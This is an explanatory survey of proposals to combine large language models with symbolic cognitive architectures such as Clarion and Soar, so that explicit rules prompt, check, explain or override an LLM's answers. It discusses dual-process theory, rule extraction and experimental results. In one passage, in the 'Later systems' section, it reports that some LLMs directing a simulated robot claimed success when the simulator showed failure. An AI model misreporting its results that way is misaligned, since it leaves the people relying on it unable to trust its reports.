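# Using Explicit Symbolic Processing to Check, Explain and Override the Answers of Large Language Models

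## The proposal: an LLM as intuition, with explicit reasoning above it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue text one word or word-fragment at a time. LLMs answer questions fluently on almost any subject, but their knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, so nobody can look up a rule and check an answer against it. Symbolic programs, an older kind of AI, work only from rules and facts that people have written down, which lets a person trace each conclusion but limits what the programs can answer. Researchers have tried to combine the two since the 1990s, under names such as "neuro-symbolic" or "hybrid" systems.

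Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed one such combination in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) and developed it in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (2025). The design comes from psychology and has two levels. One or more LLMs form the bottom level and serve as intuition. The top level uses explicit knowledge, meaning rules and facts in a form that a person can read and a program can apply. It starts the LLMs, checks their answers and sometimes replaces them.

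### Implicit and explicit processes

Dual-process theory holds that human thinking involves two kinds of process. Implicit processes run largely outside awareness, as when a speaker hears that a sentence is ungrammatical but can't say why. Explicit processes are accessible to consciousness and proceed in steps the person can report, as in long division. Sun's *Dual-Process Theories, Cognitive Architectures, and Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Models* finds early versions of the idea in Kant and William James, and experimental support in later research on implicit memory and implicit learning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized it in 2011 under the names System 1 (intuition) and System 2 (reasoning).

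Intuition and explicit reasoning can disagree, as laboratory experiments on belief bias show. Belief bias is the tendency to find an argument more acceptable when one believes its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion follows. *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control* describes experiments in which Evans and colleagues gave people syllogisms such as "All birds have wings; all crows are birds; therefore, all crows have wings". Belief and logic agree in this example, but they conflict when a valid argument ends in "all apples are meat products", which feels wrong even though it follows from the premises. On the usual interpretation, the feeling comes from implicit processing and the judgement of validity from explicit processing.

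Kahneman distinguishes the two types largely by speed, but that distinction has not held up well. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, people give only slightly fewer analytical answers under time pressure or while doing a second task, and when they get a chance to rethink, most of their final analytical answers are the ones they gave at first. Speed is also only one of the 22 attributes that *Dual Process Theory* lists as having been assigned to the intuitive type by various theories. Even six two-way contrasts allow 64 combinations, and a strict two-type theory allows only two of them. The psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich narrowed the definition. In their table, which *Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD to test predictions* adapts, the types differ by definition in autonomy and in their demand on working memory (the small store that holds what a person is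 currently thinking about), while "fast" and "slow" are only typical features.

Sun distinguishes intuition from explicit reasoning by how each represents knowledge. In a 1994 book, Sun described "two distinct 'levels' with qualitatively different mechanisms", whose knowledge overlaps considerably but takes different forms. On the explicit level, a concept is a discrete symbol that a rule can refer to by name. On the implicit level, the same concept is a pattern spread over many units of a network, none of which represents it alone. Sun also attributes precision and certainty to explicit, symbolic processes. Sun doesn't use speed to distinguish the levels because intuition can be slow, as when someone puts a problem aside and the answer comes to them much later. In Sun's simulations, implicit processes were generally faster than explicit ones for skills, but generally not for reasoning about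 facts.

The choice matters for LLMs because a model that works on a problem for an hour is slow, yet may still count as implicit by Sun's criterion.

Sun also disagrees with Evans about how intuition and explicit reasoning interact. For Evans, intuition supplies a default answer and reasoning occasionally intervenes. Sun thinks that explicit reasoning can be active from the start and that each can steer the other, so the top level in Sun's design does more than filter finished answers.

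### Clarion, before and after LLMs

A computational cognitive architecture is a computer model of the mind as a whole, one that researchers can run and compare with human behaviour. Sun has developed an architecture called Clarion since the 1990s. It has four subsystems:

- The action-centred subsystem selects actions, using procedural knowledge (knowing how to do things).
- The non-action-centred subsystem stores facts and reasons with them, usually at the direction of the action-centred one.
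- The motivational subsystem holds drives, such as hunger or the wish for achievement, and the goals that serve them.
- The metacognitive subsystem monitors and regulates the others, for instance by setting goals and selecting methods of reasoning.

Each subsystem has a top and a bottom level. At the top level, a concept is represented by a "chunk", a single node that stands for a set of dimension-value pairs. A chunk for a knife might contain (type: utensil), (edge: sharp) and (usual place: kitchen). Rules connect condition chunks to a conclusion chunk, as in "if the task is to fetch a knife, go to the kitchen". At the bottom level, the features that define a chunk are separate nodes in a neural network. Sun calls these nodes microfeatures. Each chunk is linked to its own microfeatures, so an active chunk switches them on (top-down activation), and active microfeatures can switch on a chunk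 (bottom-up activation). *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes how rules and learned tendencies "jointly propose behavior" and how either level may guide the other.

Researchers disagree about how well Clarion fits human data. The tutorial by Sun, Helie and Wilson, *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, lists simulations of tasks that range from learning an artificial grammar to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and in 2025 Sun wrote that Clarion accounts for a wider range of data than other architectures do. But *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) credits ACT-R, an older rival, with simulating more kinds of behaviour. The simulations tested the original Clarion, so their results do not automatically apply to a version with a different mechanism at its bottom level.

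That machinery used to be a three-layer neural network. Sun acknowledges that such a small network cannot hold anything close to a person's implicit knowledge, and that it suffers from "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning wipes out old. Clarion also could not use natural language. LLMs promised to help with all of these problems. Sun considered five ways of adding them, some of them peripheral, such as turning a visual scene into a description, and chose the most extensive, in which LLMs take over all the implicit processes. This design uses several LLMs, each trained further for its own job, with separate ones for selecting actions and for reasoning.

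The links between the levels changed too. Top-down activation became a prompt (the text an LLM is given to work on), and bottom-up activation became the text the LLM returns. Sun also considered passing information through embeddings (the vectors of numbers with which an LLM represents text) or the old chunks, but chose ordinary language as the most natural for an LLM.

This makes the two levels harder to connect. In the old Clarion, a fixed link joined each chunk to its microfeatures, so the two levels matched by construction. An LLM's sentence has no such link to a rule, so before a rule can apply, something has to work out which of the rule's concepts the sentence is about. Sun says LLMs can do this translation as well. Using language also blurs the line between the levels a little, since both now work with words, which are symbols. The levels remain distinct because the bottom one passes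 words through the weights of an LLM, while the top one can process them with an inference engine, a program that draws conclusions by applying stated rules.

### Why liken an LLM to intuition?

Sun defines intuition as understanding without explicit reason, and instinct as a relatively fixed pattern of response to the environment, also without explicit reason. In Sun's view, LLMs "correspond roughly" to both.

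Much of the case rests on how intuition develops. People acquire it through repeated experience, unconsciously picking up statistical patterns. Training similarly adjusts an LLM's weights little by little until they capture the patterns in an enormous amount of text. A single sentence may contain little intuition, but Sun argues that sentences from a vast number of sources together contain a fair amount. The argument for instinct is much the same, but concerns habits of action rather than habits of thought.

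Intuition and LLMs also seem to work in similar ways. A person with a hunch goes straight to the most likely inference, skips the alternatives, and may put the thought into words without planning the sentence. An LLM also produces its text piece by piece, with no explicit procedure controlling the steps. In both cases, it is hard to inspect how the answer was reached.

Some experimental evidence supports treating an LLM as intuition. Sun cites Dasgupta and colleagues, who found in 2022 that the content of an argument affects LLMs' reasoning much as it affects people's. Belief bias belongs to the same family of errors. Sun calls such findings preliminary, which seems right because two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons.

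One objection is that intuition comes from living in the world, while an LLM has only text. Sun replies that language is part of anyone's experience and mirrors the rest closely enough for intuition to come from either. A harder objection is that newer LLMs such as DeepSeek R1 are trained to be good at complex mathematics, which seems to go beyond intuition. Sun answers that human intuition can also be trained. A chess master may see a good move before analysing any lines, and a practised logician may reason correctly without consciously going through the steps, so good performance alone does not show that an explicit process produced it.

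This is a fair point about evidence, but it also makes the claim very hard to refute, because any feat of reasoning could then count as well-trained intuition. Sun also argues that LLMs, much like unaided human intuition, have only limited symbolic abilities, but this argument has weakened as the models have improved. Even an LLM that reasons well may still need a separate symbolic level, and Sun thinks it does.

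Checking does not depend on the analogy between LLMs and intuition being exact, because a rule that catches a wrong answer will catch it whatever process produced it. The analogy helps us guess which errors to expect, namely answers that sound right but do not follow logically.

### The three roles of the top level

In 2024 Sun gave the explicit level three roles. A kitchen assistant that plans dinner for six people, one of whom is allergic to peanuts, can illustrate them.

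1. The top level provides the prompts that set the LLM to work. The number of guests and the time available are on record, so the top level puts them into a request for a main course for six that takes no more than an hour.
2. It verifies, rectifies, refines or explains the LLM's result, using explicit knowledge. Suppose the LLM proposes chicken satay. A stored fact lists peanuts among the ingredients, and a stored rule forbids any dish that contains something a guest is allergic to. The assistant can turn the dish down, or change the sauce, and it can show the host the rule.
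3. It supplements or even supplants the result when the situation calls for it. The LLM gives a roasting time from its general knowledge, while the top level holds the figure from the oven's manual. The host gets the manual's figure.

The 2025 version is nearly the same, though Sun now introduces the roles as what the top level does "in one scenario", and the third mentions only supplanting. (Clarion also has general methods for combining the two levels' answers, among them a weighted random choice between the levels.)

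The second role includes several jobs, some harder than others. To verify an answer, the system only has to accept or reject it. To rectify an answer, it has to find a better one, and to explain an answer, it has to give a reason that actually supports it.

Both papers specify a design, but neither measures how well the checking works. The 2024 paper contains one informal trial, which was of prompting. An LLM failed to solve a riddle, then solved it after Sun added a hint. The 2025 paper reports no experiments. Its appendix describes the new Clarion part by part, and Sun calls this appendix a "brief (partial) specification".

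Even in the main worked example from 2025, no explicit rule checks the LLM's answer. Someone asks a household agent to bring a knife in an unfamiliar house. The agent searches its explicit knowledge for an action and finds nothing. Its action LLM can only recommend thinking the matter over, so the request passes to the non-action-centred subsystem. The search of explicit knowledge there also finds nothing, and the reasoning LLM returns "try the kitchen of the house". The agent goes to the kitchen. The suggestion is sensible, but the top level did nothing except pass the question on. Evidence about checking therefore has to come from other systems, which pair LLMs with programs from logic and computer science.

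### The vocabulary of checking

Such programs fit Sun's design fairly easily, because Sun leaves open the choice of inference engine for the top level. The candidates Sun names are a set of if-then production rules, a psychological model of "mental logic" and a theorem prover. The dinner example will introduce the terms used in work on these programs.

A specification explicitly states the requirements a correct answer must meet, such as no peanuts, six portions and an hour at most. A checker is any program that accepts or rejects an answer by comparing it with a specification.

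A checker is sound if it never accepts an answer that breaks the specification, and complete if it never rejects an answer that meets it. Let *S* be the set of answers that meet the specification and *A* the set the checker accepts. Soundness means *A* ⊆ *S*, completeness means *S* ⊆ *A*, and a checker with both properties accepts exactly the answers in *S*. Either property is trivial to get by itself, since a program that rejects every menu is sound and one that accepts every menu is complete. Real checkers often give up some completeness to stay sound, for example by rejecting any dish with an ingredient they cannot identify.

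A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. Given the host's requirements and a list of recipes, it either finds a menu that meets every requirement or reports that there is none, though it may run out of time on a hard enough problem. A solver can also test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. To test whether "all birds have wings" and "all crows are birds" imply "all crows have wings", we give the solver both premises and the denial of the conclusion, "some crow has no wings". The solver reports that the three cannot all be true, so the conclusion follows.

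Many proofs are too intricate for a solver to find alone. In a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, a person or an LLM writes a proof in a formal language, and a small trusted core called the kernel checks every step. No matter who wrote the proof or how they found it, a reader needs only to trust the kernel and check that the formal statement of the theorem matches the intended one.

That last condition applies to every kind of checker, because soundness is relative to a specification. If the host forgot to record a second guest's shellfish allergy, a sound checker will still accept a prawn curry. This is a false acceptance, meaning that a wrong answer is accepted, whether the fault lies in the checker, the specification, or the translation of the LLM's words into a form the checker can process.

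## Where the top level gets its rules and facts

A top level can check an answer only against its explicit knowledge, which often consists of more facts than rules. The rule about guests' allergies takes one line, but to apply it the kitchen assistant needs an ingredient list for every dish the LLM might propose. If the LLM suggests a stew that is missing from the recipe file, the assistant has no basis for accepting or rejecting it.

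Sun lists several sources for the top level's knowledge: instructions from people, external tools and documents, rules that Clarion extracts from its own bottom level, and rules that an LLM writes when prompted.

### People and documents

The simplest method is for a person to write the rule. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, simulated an experiment in which people ran an imaginary sugar factory. At each step they chose the size of the workforce, *W*, and tried to hold production at a target. Production was 2*W* minus the previous step's production, plus a little noise, but nobody told the participants this. Some of them got a hint to choose the level halfway between current production and the target. The hint is correct because reaching a target *T* from production *P* requires 2*W* − *P* = *T*, so *W* = (*T* + *P*)/2.

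People with the hint hit the target an average of 4.00 times in 10, compared with 1.97 without it. Clarion scored 4.07 with the same hint built into its top level and 2.28 without it. Neither people nor Clarion came close to 10, even with a correct rule. Clarion fell short partly because its top level had only a fifth of the weight in choosing each action.

Clarion can also learn rules by testing candidates. In the factory simulation, it tried formulas from a list, starting with the simplest, and deleted those that predicted badly. The list contained the factory's true formula only because the modellers had included formulas of that form.

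There are usually too many facts to enter by hand. *Generating Chunks for Cognitive Architectures*, by Bajaj, Pearce and colleagues, describes an ACT-R model that draws analogies between sports. Researchers had entered facts about eight sports for it by hand. To speed this up, the team used GPT-3.5, an LLM from 2023, to turn each sentence in Wikipedia articles on 22 sports into a triple such as (player, hits, ball). This produced about 8,800 triples. Automatic filters then removed the irrelevant ones, including facts about particular people and events, such as (Li Xiaoxia, winner, World Cup), and left about 1,600.

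The filters test only whether a triple is relevant, so somebody still has to read the 1,600 to check whether they are true. The model also sometimes failed to match "hit" with "hits", and a rule that uses one form will miss a fact that uses the other.

### Rules extracted from the bottom level

People often master a skill before they can describe it. Clarion has an algorithm for getting from the skill to the description, called Rule-Extraction-Refinement, which Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, applied to a task of steering a simulated submarine through a minefield. After each action, the algorithm works as follows:

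1. **Extraction.** If the action succeeded and no existing rule covers the case, the algorithm creates a rule. The condition lists the exact current value of every input, and the conclusion is the action just taken.
2. **Counting.** For each rule, and for each variant of its condition that differs by one value, the algorithm keeps two counts. The positive matches, *PM*, are the times when the condition held, the agent took the action and the result was good. The negative matches, *NM*, are the times when the result was bad.
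3. **Generalization.** If the rule clearly beats a catch-all rule that recommends the same action in every situation, and a wider condition scores better still, the wider condition replaces the old one.
4. **Specialization.** If the rule does poorly against the catch-all rule, and a narrower condition scores better, the narrower one replaces it.
5. **Deletion.** If the narrowing leaves a condition that no situation can meet, the algorithm deletes the rule.

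An action counts as a success when *r* + γ max<sub>*b*</sub> *Q*(*y*, *b*) − *Q*(*x*, *a*) exceeds a threshold. Here *Q*(*x*, *a*) is the bottom level's estimate of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *x*, *r* is the reward the agent received, *y* is the new state, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The outcome therefore has to be sufficiently good compared with the bottom level's estimate. Because these estimates help determine what becomes a rule, they are one way for the bottom level's errors to reach the top level. When feedback is immediate, the test can simply be whether *r* exceeds a threshold.

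To compare two conditions, the algorithm first estimates how often the action succeeds under each:

*s*(*C*) = (*PM* + 1) / (*PM* + *NM* + 2)

The added 1 and 2 stop a condition with a single lucky success from scoring 100%; it gets 2/3 instead. The information gain of condition *A* over condition *B* is then

*IG*(*A*, *B*) = log₂ *s*(*A*) − log₂ *s*(*B*)

which is positive when *A* has the better estimated success rate.

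Suppose a household agent fetches either knives or hammers, in the morning or in the evening. One evening it goes to the kitchen for a knife and finds one, so it creates the rule "if the object is a knife and it is evening, go to the kitchen". After 22 trips to the kitchen, the counts might look like this:

| Condition for going to the kitchen | *PM* | *NM* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife, evening (the current rule) | 7 | 1 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
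| Knife, morning or evening | 11 | 1 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| Knife or hammer, evening | 7 | 5 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Any object, any time (catch-all) | 11 | 11 | 12/24 = 0.50 |

The rule's gain over the catch-all is log₂(0.80/0.50), or 0.68, which is high enough to generalize the rule if the threshold is 0.5. Adding mornings gains another 0.10, while adding hammers loses 0.49, so the algorithm adds mornings. The rule no longer depends on the time of day and becomes "if the object is a knife, go to the kitchen". Its counts start again from zero.

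For the version of Clarion with LLMs, Sun simplified rule refinement. The algorithm tests whether it can drop a whole condition, goes back to the rule's previous version if the more general rule fails, and deletes a failing rule that has no previous version. Suppose the family moves its knives to the dining room. The general rule fails, so the agent goes back to "knife, in the evening". When that fails too, the agent deletes it because it has no previous version.

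Generalization can also go too far. In their Clarion tutorial, Sun and colleagues describe a learner who has to predict the next item in the repeating sequence 1 2 3 2 3 4. The learner may start with the rule that 1 2 3 2 3 leads to 4, then drop conditions until only "2 3 leads to 4" remains. But the first 2 3 in the sequence leads to 2, so the learner has to make the rule more specific again.

This counting requires a fixed list of inputs, each with a few possible values, and situations that recur. Clarion's old network had such inputs, but an LLM works on sentences, which seldom recur word for word. Killian and Sun (2025), in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, propose using short runs of words as conditions instead. They put SBERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector of numbers, at Clarion's bottom level. A window slides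 along the text and picks out n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words), and a modified Rule-Extraction-Refinement algorithm builds rules from them. The task is to predict personality from a collection of essays. An invented example is a rule that predicts high anxiety for an essay containing "can't stop worrying".

In their abstract, Killian and Sun say that ongoing experiments show potential for better performance and explainability, but they give no figures. The abstract is evidence that someone can build such a system, but not that its rules predict well. Also, SBERT returns vectors, whereas the LLMs in Sun's full design answer in sentences.

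Rules about exact words miss paraphrases. *From Semantics to Symbols* describes a method that maps a text to a fixed vocabulary of concepts and then learns logical rules over those concepts. This restores the fixed list of inputs but loses anything outside the vocabulary. According to *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026), most existing methods produce rules that are not grounded in the LLM's internal workings, a weakness that matters more for explaining an answer than for checking one.

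Extracted rules are also limited as checks because they recommend actions that have worked before, while a checker needs rules that identify unacceptable answers. If the LLM proposes looking for a knife in the dining room and the rule recommends the kitchen, the agent can detect the disagreement, but both suggestions may be good. The algorithm also responds to a failure by narrowing or deleting a rule, not by adding a prohibition, so it would never produce anything like the peanut rule.

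### Rules that an LLM writes on request

Asking an LLM for rules avoids the counting altogether. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, tried this with Soar, a cognitive architecture that runs on if-then rules in a specialized notation. Their test was the water-jug puzzle, in which one might have to measure out 1 litre with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. (Fill the small jug and empty it into the large one, fill it again and top up the large one, and 1 litre remains.)

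In their system, an LLM reads the puzzle in plain English and writes Soar rules, using Soar's documentation and a store of earlier successful rules. Soar runs the rules, and an LLM acting as critic then reads the record of the run and suggests changes for the next round.

Without an example to follow, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen-Max wrote working rules for any of the team's 100 puzzles. With one example, they succeeded on 55 and 66 respectively. The full system succeeded on 91 with Qwen-Max and on 86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro. The Gemini models date from early 2025, so the zero scores are weak evidence about current LLMs.

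Hand-written rules solved 84 puzzles but took about 27,000 decision cycles on average, while the shortest solutions averaged about 8. The LLM's rules took 14 to 16. Yuan and colleagues chose a basic, unoptimized set of hand-written rules, so this isn't a fair comparison between LLMs and experts. The LLM made sensible improvements that an expert might also have made, such as never returning to a combination of water levels already visited.

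Success fell most without the critic's feedback, by 23%, compared with 17% without the documentation and 14% without the growing store of examples. The critic could help this much partly because a water-jug puzzle has a definite goal, so Soar can run a set of rules and check whether they reach it, which isn't possible for a rule about food allergies.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NL2CA*, used LLMs to record what people already know. They had 34 drivers handle three difficult situations in virtual reality, then interviewed them about their decisions. An LLM translated each interview passage into linear temporal logic, a notation for how facts hold over time, and other LLMs criticized and revised the translation. On a hard benchmark of such translations, this method got 80.6% right, compared with 94.4% for GPT-4 with a person correcting it.

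Only formulas of the form "always, if *a* then *b*" became rules, because simple if-then rules can't express "until" or "eventually". Reinforcement learning then gave more weight to the rules that led to the same choices as the drivers had made. For comparison, the team also had the LLM fill in whatever the drivers seemed to have left out. The success rates over 50 runs were, in percent:

| Source of the rules | Highway | Intersection | Lane change | Average |
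|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, by hand | 25.0 | 75.0 | 95.9 | 65.3 |
| Interviews, taken literally | 58.7 | 85.7 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Interviews, with the LLM's additions | 12.0 | 76.6 | 63.8 | 50.8 |

Most of the advantage over the experts comes from the highway. The experts' rules led to a decision slightly more often (a reasoning success of 99.5% against 95.7%) and had a higher average completion rate (93.1% against 90.5%). The clearest result is that the LLM's additions lowered success in all three situations. Deng and colleagues suspect that the extra conditions made the rules too narrow. At least in this experiment, the LLM was better at recording the drivers' knowledge than at guessing what they had left out.

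### Coverage and upkeep

LLMs reduce the labour of writing rules, but so far mainly in small, well-defined settings. A water-jug puzzle has three kinds of action (fill, empty and pour), and the driving agents received precisely labelled scenes instead of camera images. A kitchen assistant, by contrast, must handle an open-ended list of dishes, ingredients and guests, and no one can say in advance when its knowledge is complete.

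Rules that are easy to produce also create more work later, because someone has to find the false ones, the duplicates and the contradictions. Deng and colleagues compare each new rule with the five most similar existing ones and discard it if it means the same as one of them. Two contradictory rules would both pass this check. The team relies on the reinforcement learning to resolve such conflicts, which works only where there is a record of what people did.

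Even a correct rule can become outdated. If the host buys a new oven but the assistant still has the old oven's manual, the assistant will replace a good roasting time from the LLM with a bad one, because its explicit knowledge overrides the LLM's answer.

Clarion has a partial remedy for the rules it extracts. At the end of each episode, such as a game or a sequence of actions, it multiplies a rule's counts of successes and failures by 0.9, so older evidence carries less weight. The success count of a rule that succeeds once per episode therefore never exceeds about 9. If the rule then starts to fail once per episode, its failures outweigh its successes after seven episodes. Without the discount, a rule with 100 successes would need 101 failures before they outweighed its successes.

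This remedy depends on feedback, and in the tutorial by Sun and colleagues it applies only to rules that Clarion has extracted or guessed, not to the fixed rules that people supply. Prohibitions are especially hard to keep current because they prevent the experience that would show they are out of date. An assistant that rejects every dish with peanuts will never learn from its dinners that the allergic guest has moved away. The host has to tell it, or whoever entered the allergy has to record which guest has it, so that the assistant can drop the restriction when that guest isn't coming.

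## Starting and directing the LLM with explicit prompts

In Sun's design, the top level writes the LLM's prompts, so it controls the question and the facts that come with it. A prompt has to supply more information than the old links between chunks and microfeatures did, because an LLM's weights contain nothing about the agent's current situation, such as who tonight's guests are or what house it is in.

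### What goes into a prompt

In the appendix to the 2025 paper, Sun lists what the action-centred subsystem gathers before it chooses an action. It always takes the current state (usually a verbal description of what the agent perceives), the current goal and the contents of working memory. Clarion's working memory is a small set of slots that briefly hold text, and the subsystems use it to pass messages to each other. The action-centred subsystem may also add the results of earlier reasoning, notes on previous attempts, past successes and failures, and stored facts about people or objects.

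An agent with a long history can't put all of it into every prompt, so the metacognitive subsystem rates each memory for importance (an LLM can do this), relevance (the similarity between embeddings) and recency. Sun doesn't specify how to weigh the three ratings. An allergy that the host mentioned two years ago scores low on recency, so it will reach the prompt only if its importance and relevance ratings are high enough to compensate.

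The top level can prompt an LLM for an action, thoughts about the current attempt, general reasoning about a problem, or a reflection on a finished attempt. The LLM returns thoughts and reflections as ordinary text, which goes into working memory, where the action-centred subsystem can read it.

*Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) gives some idea of how much such additions help. It reports tests of a dual-process agent other than Clarion, with and without a memory module and a self-reflection module. The basic agent completed 24.0% of its tasks. Memory alone raised this to 26.9%, self-reflection alone to 41.3%, and both together to 43.2%. On medium-length tasks, however, success fell from 11.9% to 9.0% with both modules.

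### Fetching a knife in an unfamiliar house

Sun's example of the household agent and the knife shows how the prompts travel.

| Acting part | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Action-centred subsystem, top level | Searches its action rules and finds nothing that applies | A prompt asking the action LLM for an action |
| Action LLM | Lacks knowledge of this house, so recommends reasoning about the attempt | The goal and the record of the attempt so far, through working memory |
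| Non-action-centred subsystem, top level | Searches its stored facts and finds nothing relevant | A prompt with the same record to the reasoning LLM |
| Reasoning LLM | Draws on general knowledge of where people keep knives | "Try the kitchen of the house", through working memory |
| Action-centred subsystem | Chooses to go to the kitchen | A movement |

In each subsystem, the top level searches its own knowledge and prompts its LLM at the same time. Once in the kitchen, the agent follows much the same steps to work out where to look. If the whole attempt fails, an LLM in the metacognitive subsystem writes a reflection on what went wrong, which becomes part of the input for the next attempt.

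In this example, the action LLM makes the decision to stop and think, although Sun's specification also allows the top level to make it. The reasoning LLM receives a record of only the starting situation, so its answer would suit almost any house. If the record had included the host carving a roast in the dining room, the LLM might well have sent the agent there instead.

### Choosing a method or running a search

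The top level can also tell the LLM how to reason. Sun's example is the riddle of how to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others. The top level might direct the reasoning LLM to divide the problem into parts, look for an analogy, or do both and have another LLM combine the results. An analogy with a pyramid would help, because the solution is to plant three trees in a triangle and the fourth on a mound in the middle. If the answer isn't good enough, the top level can start another round and include the previous answer in the prompt.

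A search takes more control away from the LLM. Sun suggested in 2024 that explicit processes could run standard search methods through repeated prompts. Suppose the kitchen assistant has to plan a menu with a main course, a starter and a dessert, and prompts the LLM for three options at a time. In a depth-first search, it picks the first main course, prompts for starters to go with it, picks the first starter and prompts for desserts. It goes back to other options only if a menu fails, so the search can finish in as few as three prompts. In a breadth-first search, it prompts for starters for all three main courses before prompting for any desserts, which takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 prompts and produces 27 menus.

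A third method, A\*, always extends the partial menu *n* with the lowest value of

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the cost so far, such as cooking time, and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come. A\* is certain to find the cheapest menu on offer only if *h* never overestimates, and nobody can promise that if *h* is an LLM's guess.

The alternative is a single prompt that asks the LLM to think step by step. This costs less to run, and the LLM may well consider several menus and abandon some, but the assistant can't intervene until the text is finished. With repeated prompts, the assistant keeps the list of unexplored menus and can apply the peanut rule to each main course before asking for starters. In the breadth-first search, rejecting one main course early saves four prompts. Sun counts Tree of Thought among the single-prompt techniques, though in its best-known version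 a separate program runs the search. Both approaches are limited to dishes that the LLM proposes.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues more generally for borrowing control structures from cognitive science and older AI, because researchers already know a good deal about which method suits which problem.

### A Soar robot that asks an LLM where things go

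The best measurements come from a group at the Center for Integrated Cognition that works with Soar. Their agent originally learned new tasks from a person's instructions, and asked that person when it didn't know something, such as where to put a mug. The group changed it to ask an LLM first.

One of the prompts in Kirk, Wray and Laird's *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* (2023) begins with two solved examples, one of which says that a package addressed to Gary belongs in Gary's office. It then gives the new task ("tidy kitchen"), the robot's location and the object the robot has noticed, a mug in the dish rack, and ends where the goal should follow. The agent fills in these details from its own situation. The examples steer the LLM towards short, plain sentences, the only kind the agent's parser handles well.

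Good prompts were not enough. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, tested a fuller method called STARS, which works in three stages:

1. The agent collects many likely replies to each prompt, using a technique called beam search.
2. It simulates using each reply. Can it parse the sentence, can it see the objects mentioned, and can it do what the goal requires? If not, it sends the LLM a short correction, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet."
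3. It gives GPT-4 a numbered list of the surviving replies and asks for the number of the most reasonable one.

GPT-3 generated the replies. In simulated tests, a one-armed robot had to put away 35 objects in a kitchen, 15 groceries, and 12 objects in an office. The success score was the percentage of required conditions that held at the end, such as "the mug is in the cupboard" and "the cupboard is closed". These conditions were based on one user's preferences.

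| Method | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template, likeliest reply | 52.5 | 66.7 | 35.7 |
| Beam search, likeliest reply | 50.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
| Beam search, GPT-4 chooses | 40.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
| Beam search and analysis, likeliest reply | 77.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| All three stages (STARS) | 77.5 | 94.4 | 92.9 |
| STARS, with the user answering yes or no | 100 | 100 | 100 |

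Collecting more replies didn't improve the results by itself, and letting GPT-4 choose among unanalysed replies didn't help either. The large gains came after the agent used its explicit knowledge of its own abilities and surroundings to remove or repair the unusable replies. GPT-4's choice helped only after this step, and only for the groceries and the office. The table reports one run per method, but the standard deviations over ten runs of STARS were only about two points.

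The basic template also reached 100% with a user's help, but in the kitchen the user had to supply 403 words instead of 127. STARS used more than three times as many tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write) as the template. Part of this token use is needed only once, because Soar compiles what the agent has learned into rules. When the user gave the same task again, the robot completed it without the LLM.

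This is early work, first posted in June 2023. More than 70% of GPT-3's replies in the kitchen task were unusable, partly because the agent's own parser was limited, so a reply that failed the analysis wasn't necessarily bad advice. The 70% figure is also a poor guide to how current LLMs would perform. Better models will still need the other tests, however, because an LLM can't take into account that this particular robot can't pick up the dish rack unless it is given that information.

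### Later systems

STARS leaves the final choice to an LLM. In *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models*, Joshi and Ustun (2023) proposed, but did not build, a system in which the cognitive architecture makes that choice instead, using its own memories to score the LLM's replies.

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a Soar system that recommends films and local businesses. Soar reaches an "impasse" when its rules don't settle what to do next, for instance because one rule ranks *Dune* first for its genre and another ranks *The Godfather* first for its rating. CogRec then writes the user's profile, the candidates and the reason for the impasse into a prompt for DeepSeek-V3. It turns the reply into a new rule, so it doesn't have to query the LLM again in similar cases.

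On a standard set of film ratings, CogRec's top ten suggestions included the user's actual next film 31.2% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the LLM alone and 5.1% for Soar alone. The gain over the LLM is modest. The comparison with Soar is uneven because Soar alone had about 20 hand-written rules, while CogRec started with about 500 that the LLM had written.

The Ann Arbor group's own work has moved more slowly. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) describe a robot chef whose Soar agent would query an LLM and check the replies against its own knowledge of the kitchen. They report only simple trials with ChatGPT and say the group has done little to connect an LLM to its newest agent. Yuan and colleagues also say that proposals for combining LLMs with Soar lack robust experimental validation.

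Other researchers have put the LLM in charge. In *From Language to Action* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet directed a simulated robot and completed both test tasks every time, though it took 30 to 150 seconds per request. Some of the models tested reported success when the simulator showed they had failed. A controller that keeps its own record of the world could catch that mistake.

### Prompts that weaken the check

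A prompt can weaken a later check by giving away the expected answer, because the LLM's agreement then means little. Suppose the assistant wants to know whether the roasting time in its manual is still right. It could ask the LLM "Is 90 minutes correct?" or "How long should this roast take?" and compare the reply with the manual. To use invented numbers, say the manual has an 80% chance of being right, and the LLM says yes to the first question 95% of the time when the manual is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. A yes then raises the chance that the manual is right only from 80% to 81%. If the LLM's answer to the open question matches a correct manual 80% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, a match raises that chance to 97%.

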